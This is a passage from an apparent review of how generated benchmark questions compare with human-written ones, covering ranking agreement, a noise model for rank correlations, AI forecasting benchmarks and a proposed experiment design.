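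The questions also differed. Real users often asked vague questions, while GPT-4o's were specific and easier to answer. The rankings disagreed even on measures that don't use a reference answer, so the questions alone can apparently change which model looks best. Van Elburg and colleagues did no significance tests because they compared so few systems, and with about 100 questions per test, some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

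In 2026, Bommarito tested Majurski and Matuszek's claim with generated documents instead of generated questions. He ranked 24 embedding models by how well they helped identify a document's subject, using SHELF and two collections that people had written and cataloged. The rank correlation between SHELF and passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, was 0.870. It was 0.765 between SHELF and library catalog records, and 0.958 between the two human collections.

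That last figure is a useful baseline, because even two hand-built tests don't agree perfectly. Most comparisons of generated and hand-built tests lack one, so it's hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.8 is disappointing or about as good as possible.

Before extending the comparison to three more kinds of task, Bommarito decided that a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, would count as agreement. All eight comparisons passed, and they still passed after he removed the three weakest models, although the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.93. The eight comparisons reuse many of the same documents, so their results are not independent.

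The scores themselves didn't carry over. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF, 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalog records. One reason is that generated documents often name their own subject: 19% of SHELF documents did so in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting the words that name the subject lowered SHELF scores by about 3 points but barely changed the ranking. A library could therefore use SHELF to choose a model, but not to predict how many of its own books the model would classify correctly.

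### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement would arise even if generated and hand-built tests measured exactly the same ability. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s*, and random error adds a standard deviation of *e* to each score. If the errors are independent, the expected Pearson correlation between two such tests is about

*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

For models with an average accuracy of 70%, this gives:

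| Spread of true accuracies (*s*) | 80 questions per test | 500 questions per test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 points | 0.26 | 0.68 |

With 80 questions and similar models, even two perfect tests would often rank the models differently. Gill and colleagues had five models and about 60 questions, and the models' scores on the human version of CondaQA had a standard deviation of less than 5 points. Majurski and Matuszek had 13 models with a wide range of ability and averaged their scores over 12 question sets. Having few questions and similar models could alone explain most of the difference between their results.

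But noise can't explain why nearly every model scores higher on generated questions. Nor can it explain the near-perfect scores on GPT-4.1 mini's questions, which would remain even if it wrote more of them. A builder can check for such a ceiling by running a few models before writing the full test. A mismatch between the generated questions and what real users ask is harder to detect, because that requires at least some real questions for comparison.

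### Forecasting questions by people, templates and models

The best AI forecasters do well on three benchmarks that get their questions in different ways. Metaculus' FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with each other and with professional forecasters, draws its questions from the Metaculus community. ForecastBench combines questions from forecasting sites with filled-in templates, and FutureSearch uses generated questions.

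In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten bots finished slightly behind a team of ten professionals on 99 shared questions. According to Metaculus, the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer tournament. The *p*-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1, so the two teams were close, but the professionals could still have a real advantage. Four professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

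The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system led, but its lead could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also considers AI agents close to skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, he had argued that they couldn't compete on social and political questions. When he wrote in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer cup, which is open to people and bots.

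On FutureSearch's questions, the best agents clearly beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate, but that result doesn't show how well people would have done.

The kind of question may still matter despite these results. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, quotes a report in which many forecasters said that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but struggles with geopolitics. Some added that ForecastBench favors AI because it has many data-rich questions and compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters and updated questions for autumn 2026.

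Who wrote a question also does not reliably show what it tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. People wrote these for a forecasting site, but they are much like questions from a template. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but its examples support the point.

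### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

New models join a live benchmark after its earlier questions have closed, so they often answer different questions from older models. Simple averages can then be misleading:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.05 | 0.20 | – | 0.125 |
| Forecaster B | – | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.240 |

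A has a much better average, but B did better on the only question they both answered. A common correction treats each score as the sum of a number for the question's difficulty and a number for the forecaster:

score = difficulty of the question + effect of the forecaster.

Fitting this to the table puts B ahead by 0.02. In addition to the market-price adjustment described earlier, ForecastBench uses a similar correction for its data questions. With thousands of overlapping forecasts, the estimates are far more reliable than in this small example.

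Metaculus compares forecasters directly on each question. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome and *q* is the probability that the professionals gave it. If the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −13.4. In bot-only rankings, peer scores similarly compare each bot with the others on the same question.

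These corrections can't remove the effect of the mix of questions. The sum above assumes that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If a model is better than its rival on templates but worse on human-written questions, adding more templates will improve its rank even after the corrections. FutureEval's spring results are weak evidence of this. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

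### The comparison that forecasting needs

The same models have to answer both generated and human-written forecasting questions to show whether the two kinds rank models alike. The published rankings are hard to combine. FutureSearch tested five models on its original question set, but none of them appears in the top 12 of Metaculus' spring ranking of 65 bots that used essentially the same prompt. The intervals for first and twelfth place in the Metaculus ranking also overlap.

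FABench's earlier run tested the same models on 232 agent-written questions and 300 from Polymarket, so its results can be used to compare rankings. If two models' scores vary as much from question to question as those of the two Gemini versions that Liptay and colleagues compared, sets of this size have 80% power to detect a change of about 0.033 in the models' Brier gap from one set to the other. That is more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FutureSearch's questions. The two sets also cover different topics, so a change in ranking could be due to topic rather than to who wrote the questions.

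A better experiment would keep the topics the same:

1. Give the same news articles and calendar entries to experienced human question writers and to a generator. Each writes one question per source, with the same deadline. Where a suitable data series exists, a template supplies a third question.
2. Have at least a dozen models forecast every question on the same day, without access to market prices. Include several models of similar ability, and leave out the generator.
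3. Have people resolve the questions without knowing who wrote them.
4. Compare the models' ranking on the generated questions with their ranking on the human-written ones. Then split the human-written questions randomly into halves and compare those rankings with each other, using the same number of questions in every comparison.

A generated set is good enough for ranking models if it agrees with a human-written set about as well as two human-written sets agree with each other. By the same estimate as for FABench, detecting a change of 0.02 in the gap between two models would take about 700 questions of each kind, and a change of 0.01 would take about 2,800. The human-written questions would account for most of the cost. A cheaper version could take them from a forecasting platform and have the generator write new questions on the same topics. The generator would need to work from news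 articles without seeing the originals, because otherwise it might copy their wording.
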